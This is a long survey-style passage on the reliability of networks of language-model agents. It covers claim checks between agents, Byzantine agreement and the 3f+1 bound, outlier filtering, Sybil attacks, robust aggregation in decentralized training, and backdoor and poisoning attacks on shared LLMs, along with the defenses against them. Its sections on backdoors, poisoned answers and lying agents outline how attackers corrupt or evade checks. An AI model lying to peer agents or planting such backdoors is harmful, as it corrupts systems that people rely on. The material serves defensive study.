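A check between agents reduces the transmission rate or raises the correction rate. Xie and colleagues built one that intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If any claim contradicts the record, the check returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite. It treats claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts as uncertain.

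They tested three ways of handling uncertain claims. The lightest version passes them on with a warning label. The middle version looks for evidence if the claim comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarizes others' work. The strictest does so for every uncertain claim. The table compares these versions with three simpler checks in tests with planted false claims. The results are averaged over three frameworks.

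| Check | Results free of the false claim | Results both usable and free of it | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Claim check, light | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim check, influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
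| Claim check, all agents | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The message filter and the rules on who may act next kept the false claim out of most results, but mainly by preventing the team from finishing. Both would have scored well in an evaluation that counted only contaminated results. Checking claims one at a time preserved far more of the useful work, and the lightest version of this check provided most of the benefit. The strictest version used 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the lightest and raised the share of usable results by only 5 points.

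Detecting a false claim doesn't stop it from spreading unless the system acts on the detection. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks and returns bad claims, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no check at all. Each run still used almost 35,000 tokens.

The checks slowed the error's spread but did not stop it. In a LangGraph team, the light check cut the estimated transmission rate from 42% to 7%, and the share of agents with the error at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimated correction rate was zero, so in the model the error still grows by about 12% a round at first, fast enough to double in six rounds. In a longer collaboration, it might reach most of the team.

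These results also depend on having something reliable to check against. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the tests, but a company that asks agents for a forecast has no record of the right answer. The only check may be to have a second agent make the forecast separately, which would roughly double the cost.

Huang and colleagues tried two checks that don't need a database. They instructed every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector, an extra agent that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, the two checks recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent. The combination helped most in two of the more vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat.

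An inspector that handles every message is itself a hub, and so is the component that keeps Xie and colleagues' record of confirmed claims. If that component confirms a false claim, it will let through messages that agree with the claim and block those that contradict it. An agent with the right answer would get its message back with evidence against it and a request to rewrite it. Having each recipient check its own messages would avoid relying on one component, but the amount of checking would rise with the number of links.

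## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

An inspector or a message filter can fail like any other agent, so agents in a network without a trusted member have to settle disputes themselves. The fourth premise of the argument for resilience is that they can recognize a bad agent or outvote it. Even when most agents are honest, a vote works only if the honest agents all count the same votes, and a liar can tell each of them something different. The theory assumes that the group's membership is fixed and known, because an attacker who can add members could outnumber the honest ones.

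### Three agents and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals camped around a city who must agree whether to attack. They communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors. The problem reduces to how one general can reliably send a value to the rest. All honest receivers must use the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one sent.

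With three agents, a single liar makes this impossible. Suppose the forecasting agent sends its forecast to the factory scheduler and the purchasing agent, which then compare what they received. The scheduler received 10,500, but the purchasing agent reports receiving 105,000. There are two possible explanations.

| Who is lying | Sent to the scheduler | Sent to the purchasing agent | What the purchasing agent tells the scheduler |
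|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 10,500 | 10,500 | "I received 105,000" |
| Forecasting agent | 10,500 | 105,000 | "I received 105,000" |

The scheduler receives the same messages whether the purchasing agent or the forecasting agent is lying. If the purchasing agent is lying, the scheduler has to use 10,500, because the honest forecasting agent sent that figure. Since the scheduler can't tell the two cases apart, it must also use 10,500 when the forecasting agent is lying. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent must always use the figure it received directly from the forecasting agent. The two honest agents therefore end up with different figures when the forecasting agent lies. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the lying agent can keep its later messages consistent with its lie.

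Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Suppose the forecasting agent also sends its forecast to the shipping agent, and each of the three receivers tells the other two what it received. If only the purchasing agent lies, the scheduler and the shipping agent each have two reports of 10,500 and one of 105,000, so they both use 10,500. If only the forecasting agent lies, sending 10,500 to one receiver, 50,000 to another and 105,000 to the third, the honest receivers all end up with the same three figures. No figure has a majority, but any fixed rule, such as taking the median, gives them all the same result.

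The median here is 50,000, which is no better a forecast than the others. Agreement keeps the factory and the orders consistent with each other but doesn't make the forecast right. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about a faulty sensor, and recommend having several sensors as well as several processors.

The agents can also outvote a liar without identifying it. If the forecasting agent sends 10,500 to the scheduler and the shipping agent but 105,000 to the purchasing agent, all three recipients settle on 10,500. But the scheduler can't tell whether the forecasting agent or the purchasing agent lied.

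### The 3f + 1 bound

Coping with f liars requires at least 3f + 1 agents, a bound that follows from the three-agent case. Suppose six agents had a procedure that could cope with two liars. Three agents could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One liar among the three would control two simulated agents, so the procedure would let three agents cope with one liar. That is impossible, so no such procedure exists for six agents. The same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer. The bound still holds when the agents need only reach approximately equal values.

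Protocols that tolerate f crashes need only 2f + 1 members because any two majorities share a member. But if that member lies, it can report a different decision to each majority. A group of four with one liar can wait for three replies before it decides. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one of the shared members is honest. In general, n members can wait for at most n − f replies, because the other f may never answer. Two such sets share at least n − 2f members, which is more than f only if n is at least 3f + 1.

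The procedure in Lamport and colleagues' proof assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. In practice, detecting a missing message requires a time limit, which is hard to set for language-model agents because their response times vary widely. The procedure takes nine messages to agree on one agent's value with four agents and one liar, and about four million with 16 agents and five liars. Later protocols need far fewer messages.

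The bound also assumes unsigned messages, which let a liar misreport what others told it. If agents sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the purchasing agent can forward the signed forecast of 105,000. The scheduler then has two conflicting forecasts with the same signature, which proves that the forecasting agent lied. Lamport and colleagues show that signatures let honest agents agree on what a sender said no matter how many agents lie. But if they then take a majority vote on what they have heard, the honest agents still have to outnumber the liars.

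So far, we have assumed that every agent can message every other. In a sparser network with unsigned messages, the vertex connectivity must also be more than 2f, a requirement that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) quotes from earlier work. A message can then travel along at least 2f + 1 separate routes, and liars can corrupt only a minority of them. The table applies both requirements to the ten-agent layouts from the discussion of connectivity.

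| Layout | Departures that can never split the survivors | Liars the group can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 0 |
| Star with outer ring | 2 | 1 |
| Complete graph | Any number | 3 |

### Filtering out extreme values

Sending messages along separate routes requires agents to know the network's layout, which they seldom do in a large network. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a simpler method for agents that know only their neighbors and need to agree on a number, such as a sensor reading. In the basic version, each agent repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbors' values. One liar can defeat this by never changing its value, which gradually pulls the other agents' values toward its own.

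Their filter, called W-MSR (for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), discards extreme values before averaging. It takes a parameter F, the largest number of liars an agent expects among its neighbors. In each round, an agent

1. collects its neighbors' values and sorts them,
2. discards the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F,
3. does the same with the lowest of those below its own value, and
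4. averages what is left with its own value.

Suppose four honest agents, A, B, C and D, and one liar can all message each other. The liar sends 100 to A and B and 0 to C and D. With F = 1 and equal weights, one round goes as follows.

| Agent | Own value | Values received | Discarded | New value | New value without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 100 | 11 | 28.8 |
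| B | 10 | 8, 12, 14, 100 | 8, 100 | 12 | 28.8 |
| C | 12 | 0, 8, 10, 14 | 0, 14 | 10 | 8.8 |
| D | 14 | 0, 8, 10, 12 | 0 | 11 | 8.8 |

The honest agents' values were at most 6 apart and are now 2 apart. Without the filter, they would be 20 apart. The filter also discarded two honest values, because agents can't tell which extreme values come from liars.

A liar can get past the filter by sending a less extreme value, but such a value does less damage. If a high value survives, the agent has discarded F others at least as high. At most F neighbors are liars, so at least one of these F + 1 values came from an honest agent. The honest agents' values therefore stay within the range they started in, whatever the topology.

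Whether they reach agreement does depend on the topology, but vertex connectivity predicts agreement poorly. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent has links to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. One group starts with one value and the other with a different value. With F = 2, every agent discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value, even though none is lying. The network's vertex connectivity is 5, which would be enough to tolerate two liars if the agents could use separate routes.

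*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) introduced a better measure, r-robustness, for agents with only local knowledge. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside its group. The eight-agent network is not 3-robust because each agent has only two neighbors in the other group. An agent with three such neighbors would keep at least one outside value after discarding two, and could start to move its group's values toward the other group's.

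However, that agent might be a liar, so LeBlanc and colleagues require more links between groups. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every agent in one of them must have at least F + 1 neighbors outside its group, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups must. Since there are at most F liars, at least one of these well-connected agents is honest. They prove that the filter leads to agreement if and only if the network meets this condition, provided that each liar sends all its neighbors the same value. A different condition applies when liars send different values to different neighbors.

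Lamport and colleagues warned that informal reasoning about such algorithms is especially prone to error. For example, *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) produced a machine-checked proof that the filter converges and, in the process, found several gaps in the original proof and imprecise wording in the main theorem.

### Language-model agents in agreement games

These guarantees hold for agents that follow a fixed procedure. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement through discussion alone. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer any number. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents sent each other a proposal and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when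 two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end and at least one of them had started with it.

Even without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Agents using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded in 15.8% of runs, and those using the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the larger model that there might be liars lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though no agents were lying.

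Ordinary software could solve this version in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The agents had no such rule and had to agree on a number by reading each other's proposals.

Berdoz and colleagues added one to four liars to a group of eight honest agents that used the larger model, and report that even one liar made consensus collapse. In theory, a group of nine can tolerate two liars. These liars were also weaker than Byzantine agents, because they had to send the same message to everyone. Most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents rarely agreed on a wrong number. A timeout is safer than a wrong agreement if someone notices it and the task can wait.

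The rules of the game may explain part of the collapse. With four liars, stopping required the votes of all eight honest agents, so one hesitant agent could block the group. The instructions also told honest agents in one line that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which a single liar can always prevent, but another line required this only of the honest agents.

Anand and Pappas used a similar game to test whether filtering helps. They put 15 honest agents in a complete graph with varying numbers of liars, and the liars tried to pull the group toward high or low numbers. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven liars here, but unfiltered groups often failed with only two. At one setting for the randomness of the model's output, all ten unfiltered runs with two liars failed. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help.

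The researchers then removed the highest and lowest proposals before showing the rest to the model, which raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The filter worked even when it was set for more liars than there were, as in the table, where it always removed six values from each end.

| Liars added to 15 honest agents | Runs with agreement, no filter | Runs with agreement, filter set for six liars |
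|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each result comes from ten runs. The filter helped even when no agents lied, so part of its benefit probably comes from making the task easier. After the filter removed twelve values, the model had only a few similar numbers to choose from. The filter made little difference in a sparser network, where unfiltered groups already agreed most of the time.

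The filter kept working with more liars than the bound allows, which is consistent with the theory. Beyond that bound, some strategy can defeat the group, but these liars didn't know about the filter and used a strategy it is designed to stop. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that liars could evade the filter by staying within the honest agents' range. The test also counted a run as successful whenever the honest agents ended on the same number, even if it was a liar's number.

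The mathematical guarantees also don't carry over in full, because the filter only selects which values the model receives, and the model still generates the next number. All the models in these two studies are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which might converge more reliably. A bigger obstacle is that the filter has to sort values, and plans or written answers have no numerical order.

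### The claim to exceed the one-third bound

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more liars than the classical bound allows, which is two in a group of seven. Their groups of seven had six members labeled Byzantine and still did well on school math problems. When all seven could message each other, average accuracy rose from 63% before discussion to 81% after. The researchers attribute this to the agents' skepticism toward wrong messages.

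But the agents labeled Byzantine weren't lying. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. The paper lists the same ordinary prompt for both. An accuracy of 63% means that, on average, 4.4 of the seven agents had the right answer before any discussion. At most one of these was the honest agent, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% of the time. The test also used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model did much better on them than the weaker one.

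A group with six liars and one honest agent can't be used to test the bound, because the bound concerns whether honest agents agree with each other. Lamport and colleagues note that the problem is meaningless with fewer than two honest members.

Getting the right answer to a question that agents can check is a different problem from guaranteeing agreement. An agent that can solve a math problem can reject a wrong answer however many others support it. If every honest agent can solve it, they will all give the same answer without exchanging any messages. In the generals' problem, the value exists only in the sender's message, so a receiver has nothing else to check it against. The scheduler can't work out which figure the forecasting agent sent to the purchasing agent. But if it could read the original sales chart, it could correct the forecast without a vote.

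The theorem also concerns what a group can guarantee against every possible lie, while an experiment measures average performance against the lies the researchers tried. To refute the theorem, someone would have to show a procedure with unsigned messages that always brings the honest agents to agreement, even when a third or more of the group may do anything.

Zheng and colleagues also propose CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident agents. One version uses the confidence each agent reports, and the other estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. In tests of the second version, only one of seven agents was right at first, but all seven ended with the right answer when every agent was connected to every other. That version requires reliable access to the internals of every agent's model, including the agents the group is trying to guard against. Reported confidence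 is even easier to exploit, because a lying agent can claim to be certain.

### Judging answers instead of counting them

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this weakness and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which adapts the filter to written answers. Each agent ignores the confidence that others report and scores their answers and its own from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of its neighbors' answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, but only those that score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for a set number of rounds. The network has to be (F + 1)-robust, so that discarding F neighbors doesn't leave isolated groups.

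The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after discussion. Each group had seven agents in a complete graph, and the liars gave a weak model's answers while claiming full confidence.

| Test | Model of the stronger agents | Liars | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 math problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
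| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC protected the honest agents much better, but the comparison favors it. The liars reported false confidence, an attack that targets CP-WBFT in particular and that SAC ignores by design. None of them tried the corresponding attack on SAC, which would be to write a wrong answer that scores well.

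In four of the five tests, the stronger agents would also have done slightly better by ignoring their peers. The weaker ones often gained from the discussion. In the MATH-500 test, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. SAC also needs many more model calls, since each agent calls its model once at the start and twice per round. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answers alone.

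The method guarantees that any answer an agent keeps will have scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but not that the answer is correct. This guarantee means little if agents can't tell good answers from bad ones. According to the paper, an overconfident agent may score correct answers low, discard them and stay wrong.

Jo separates the agents that judge from those that answer. Workers answer a question independently, and evaluators give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. Because no leader collects the scores, the evaluators send them to each other using a broadcast protocol that ensures all honest evaluators receive the same scores. The honest evaluators then combine the scores by the same rule, so they all choose the same answer. Lamport and colleagues described this approach for the generals.

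The rule for combining the evaluators' scores is the geometric median. Each evaluator scores an answer on five criteria, and those scores form a point in five-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. With only one criterion, it would be the ordinary median. An extreme set of scores shifts the result no more than a moderate set in the same direction, so a few lying evaluators can't move it very far.

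In one of Jo's examples, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 out of 100, and a dishonest one gave it zero. The ordinary average of all nine scores is 78.9, but the geometric median is 88.2. The method chose this answer, which was correct.

The honest evaluators were less reliable than the final choice suggests. Their scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer ranked fourth of ten, ahead of two correct ones. Most of the evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, so they might have done as well by answering the question themselves. On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the method was right 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. However, Jo assumed, without running the leader-based systems, that they would accept the answer about a third or halfway down the ranking.

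Jo then kept the eight honest evaluators and added more dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a dishonest worker's answer and zero to all the others. The method still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were in the majority. The geometric median limits how far a minority can move the scores, but the limit is looser when the minority is large and the honest scores are spread out.

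The dishonest answer was also easy to spot, because Jo made such answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random. The honest evaluators gave it an average of only 23 points. A plausible wrong answer would start with a higher score and need fewer dishonest evaluators to win. It might need none if the honest evaluators all made the same mistake.

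## False identities and poisoned contributions in open networks

In Jo's tests, seven dishonest evaluators were enough to overrule eight honest ones. If anyone can join a network, one person can run all seven. Whether honest agents can outvote dishonest ones then depends on how hard it is to create new members.

### One attacker with many identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or machine, from an identity, the name or key by which others know it. Agents on a network see only identities. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities as if they were separate members.

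Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group needs at least that many identities to tolerate f faulty ones. Ten honest agents can tolerate four false identities, because the group then has 14 and needs 13. With five false identities, it has 15 but needs 16. A thousand honest agents could tolerate 499. But if identities cost nothing to create, an attacker can make 500 almost as easily as five, so recruiting more honest agents gives little protection.

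False identities also undermine redundancy in networks that don't use voting. Suppose the ten honest agents share a network with 15 identities controlled by one attacker. If the network gives a task to three members chosen at random, all three belong to the attacker about 20% of the time.

Without a trusted authority, an agent can test newcomers itself. It might give each one a puzzle that takes so much computation that a weak machine can solve only one in the time allowed. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members. If the network admits laptops, a server as powerful as 100 laptops can get 100 identities. The tests also have to run simultaneously, or a single laptop could pass them one after another under any number of names.

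The agent could instead rely on other members to vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q dishonest identities can admit any number of others. This is a danger for any chain of vouching, including PANDA's. Even one weak attacker can gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. Suppose a network has 100 honest members and admits anyone who has passed the tests of five. The attacker can pass five members' tests under one name, then another five members' tests under a second name, and so on until it has 20 identities. Two such attackers would hold 40 of 140 identities, which the 3f + 1 rule allows, but three would hold 60 of 160, which is more than it allows.

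Douceur concludes that resource tests are safe only if all members have nearly equal resources and all test each other at once, which is unrealistic in a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, finds that these tests are nonetheless the most common proposal and that no general solution exists.

### What the remedies cost in openness

Every remedy makes identities scarce by requiring something that an attacker can't copy freely. That requirement also keeps out some honest people.

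| Remedy | What a newcomer needs | How an attacker gets more influence | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Approval from a trusted service | Deceive or take over the service | The service can refuse anyone, and nobody can join while it is down |
| Proof of resources | Computing power, storage or bandwidth | Buy or rent more hardware | People with weak hardware can't join |
| Stake | Money to deposit | Buy more of the currency | People with little money have little say |
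| Reputation | A record of good work | Work honestly under several names, then attack | Newcomers have little influence at first |

Agora's Authorizer is an explicit gatekeeper, but other gatekeepers are easier to overlook. Douceur points out that a network that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organizations that allocate those addresses, and a change in how they allocate them could weaken the network's security without anyone noticing.

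Stake is money, usually in the network's own digital currency, that a member deposits and can lose for misbehaving. If votes count in proportion to stake, extra identities bring no extra power, because 100 tokens carry the same weight under one name as they do split among ten. The 3f + 1 rule then applies to stake instead of the number of members, so dishonest members must hold less than a third of the total.

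The number of members is then a poor guide to how many failures the network can tolerate. Suppose ten members vote by stake, and one of them holds 40%. The group could tolerate three liars if each member had one vote, but with votes weighted by stake, it can't tolerate the richest member lying or a thief stealing that member's key. The threat of losing a deposit helps only if others can detect the misbehavior and the attacker stands to gain less than the deposit.

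Stake can also decide who controls a training run. Bittensor is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it pays people in tokens for AI-related work. Members called validators deposit stake and score other members' contributions, and the network normally combines their scores. But in the system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), the validator with the most stake chose which contributions entered the model and told newcomers where to find the saved model. The paper presents this as a simplification that later versions could remove, but in this version that validator acted as an orchestrator.

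### Bad updates and unusual honest ones

A network that limits false identities can still receive bad work from real participants. In a training network, averaging spreads a bad update to every copy of the model. The update may make the model worse at everything or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of a malicious minority when combining updates. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, where n is the number of updates and f is the maximum number that may be malicious.

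The table applies Krum to five updates for a model with two weights. With f = 1, each update's score is based on its distances to its two nearest neighbors.

| Worker | Change to the two weights | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 |
| B | (2, 1) | 3 |
| C | (1, 2) | 3 |
| D, honest but with different data | (4, 3) | 18 |
| E, malicious | (−10, −10) | 507 |

The ordinary average is (−0.4, −0.6), which moves both weights in the wrong direction. Krum keeps A's update and avoids the damage, but it also discards D's, so the model learns nothing from D's data.

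If E sends (0, 1) instead, its score is 3, the same as B's and C's, while D's is still 18. A network that expelled the member with the most unusual update would expel D and keep E. The distances measure how different an update is, and honest members' updates will differ when their data come from different languages or professions. The more they differ, the easier it is for an attacker to send harmful updates that look ordinary.

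### How Covenant-72B scored unvetted contributors

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a language model of the same name, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The participants, or peers, joined through Bittensor without anyone's approval. Each peer trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps at a time and then submitted a compressed update.

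A scoring system called Gauntlet decided which updates to use. In each round, a validator checked whether peers had submitted on time and whether their copies of the model were up to date. It also tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one reduced the model's loss:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here L is the loss on a small batch of data D, θ is the current model, Δ is the peer's update and β sets the size of the trial step. A helpful update has a positive score. Because scores varied a lot from round to round, Gauntlet used them to maintain a long-term ranking, similar to chess ratings. The validator selected up to 20 peers per round and scaled their updates relative to the median size, so that no very large update could dominate the average.

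Gauntlet also checked that peers had done their own work. It assigned each peer a portion of the data and compared how much the peer's update improved the model on that portion and on other data. An update copied from another peer, or submitted under a second name, should not help more on the assigned portion than elsewhere. Each identity therefore has to do separate training, so the check serves as a proof of resources in which the work is also useful.

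The tradeoff was a high barrier to entry in both runs. Each peer in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center processors. Peers in Pluralis-8B could use consumer graphics cards but needed approval from the Authorizer. Even so, someone with 80 B200s could have entered Covenant-72B as ten peers.

The 2025 version of Gauntlet discouraged false identities by paying peers according to the square of their scores. If scores rise in proportion to computing power, a person who splits ten processors among ten peers earns about a tenth as much as one who runs them as a single peer. This deters people who want money, but people who want to influence the model still have a reason to split, because every selected update had equal weight in the average and ten selected peers had ten times the influence of one.

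On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the validator used 16.9 of them. At least 70 peer identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change hands. But one participant can hold several identities, so the number of independent participants could be lower than 70.

The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. The run is good evidence that strangers with suitable hardware can train a large model together, at least to the standard of older centralized models.

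It is much weaker evidence that such a run can withstand an attack. The main text reports no test with deliberate attackers and doesn't give the number of rejected updates that were malicious rather than late, faulty or copied. Most peers also had a financial reason to cooperate. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues simulated Gauntlet's ratings with a peer that had extra data and a peer that had fallen behind, but no attacker.

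They acknowledged that some malicious peers might go undetected, and that one bad update could do harm before the peer's ranking fell. In their earlier run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, 15 peers contributed per round but validators could measure the loss for only five. At least ten updates therefore entered each round's average without a loss test that round. Limiting the size of updates reduces the harm any one can do, but not the harm from many small ones.

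### Backdoors in shared models

A loss test is also poorly suited to finding backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary text. A low share of bad data does not guarantee safety either. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the model's size or the amount of clean data.

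*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) measured how a backdoor spreads from one malicious agent among 16. Each agent trained on its own data and averaged its changes with those of three neighbors. The backdoor made a model refuse any request that contained a secret word. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbors refused between 48% and 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and data, though in one setting they had seemed unaffected for about ten rounds. The neighbors had never trained on a poisoned example, but they absorbed the behavior through averaging and could pass it on.

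Biswas and colleagues' defense, CHORUS, tests how a neighbor's model behaves before merging it. Each receiver shows the model an example of a refusal and counts how often the model imitates it, which backdoored models do much more readily. All the sender's neighbors run this test, and the majority decides. Each receiver also looks for phrases that the sender's model has memorized. Showing a model a phrase normally makes it much more likely to produce that phrase, but has little effect if the model has already memorized it.

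CHORUS cut the refusal rate to at most 2.2% and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest updates. An older method, AlignIns, which looks for updates that differ from the rest, rejected 34% to 37% of honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The agents' data differed widely, which makes honest updates look suspicious. The comparison also disadvantages AlignIns, because each agent had to reject one neighbor per round, even though most agents had no malicious neighbor.

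The protection made training take three to four times as long, and Biswas and colleagues designed it only for backdoors that cause refusals. It also assumes that most of every agent's neighbors are honest. If each agent has three neighbors, two false identities beside the same agent would control the vote on its updates. They could get an honest agent rejected or help a malicious one pass. They couldn't override the search for memorized phrases, because each receiver judges the results alone. That search caught 92% of the attacker's updates when used by itself in one setting.

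### Poisoned answers

Some networks share written answers instead of weight updates. In reinforcement learning, agents answer practice questions, reward the answers that reach the right result and train on them. The reward usually depends on the final result and the format, so an answer can earn the full reward even if its intermediate steps contain something harmful.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested poisoning attacks on small models, with a quarter of the contributions malicious. Within about 40 rounds, honest models learned to insert an irrelevant phrase into nearly all their answers. In other tests, they reproduced a false piece of arithmetic about 90% of the time and unsafe code more than half the time. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of their answers.

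Blagoev and colleagues argue that rejecting unusual answers would be a poor defense because a model that is still learning needs the rare correct ones. They had a larger model judge each answer instead. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unsafe code, but the false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, because honest answers can also be long, so the researchers suggest a length limit. The judge also accepted only about 75% of a set of good, honest solutions. The attackers did not try to fool the judge, so an attacker who did might do better.

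### Attacks inside a divided model

Rules such as Krum don't check the intermediate results that workers pass between the stages of a divided model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an attacker who controlled a single middle stage planted a backdoor in the whole model. When the trigger appeared, the model's alignment score fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

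*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against workers who try to disrupt training. Trusted verifiers between the stages compare each worker's output with a running average of that stage's earlier outputs. In tests with 128 workers in 16 stages, three of the eight workers in every stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 87% to 92% of the malicious workers, and the final loss was within about 0.01 of a run without attacks. When the researchers tested attacks one at a time, four that altered the error signals passing backward escaped detection entirely. These four raised the loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, far less than the most destructive attacks did without a defense.

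The method requires an honest majority in every stage, which the tests ensured by spreading the malicious workers evenly across stages. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and the network instead assigned workers to stages at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority. Larger stages would reduce this risk. But SENTINEL also relies on banning workers after repeated violations, and in a network without control over identities, a banned worker can rejoin under a new name.

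## Agents that make the same mistakes

If most agents in a network make the same mistake, they outvote the ones that are right, even if no agent is malicious and the mistaken agents never exchanged a message. The fifth premise of the argument for resilience excludes this by assuming that agents fail independently. Failures are correlated if several agents fail together more often than they would by chance. A common cause is one event or shared component that makes several agents fail. For errors of judgment, the common cause may be the same underlying model, similar training data or the same ambiguous instruction.

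### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five agents answer the same question and the majority decides. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and all the mistaken agents give the same wrong answer. The vote fails if three, four or five agents are wrong, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

If five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time, since 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012. The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four mistaken agents out of five. Voting thus cuts the error rate to less than a tenth of a single agent's, and five cheap agents can be more accurate than one expensive agent that is wrong 1% of the time.

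Suppose each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, and a tenth of its errors come from a common cause, such as a sentence in the instructions that every agent misreads. In 1% of tasks, all the agents are wrong together. In the other 99%, each is wrong independently with a probability of 9.1%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. A majority of five agents is then wrong on 1.6% of tasks.

| Agents | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of errors have a common cause |
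|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.00% |

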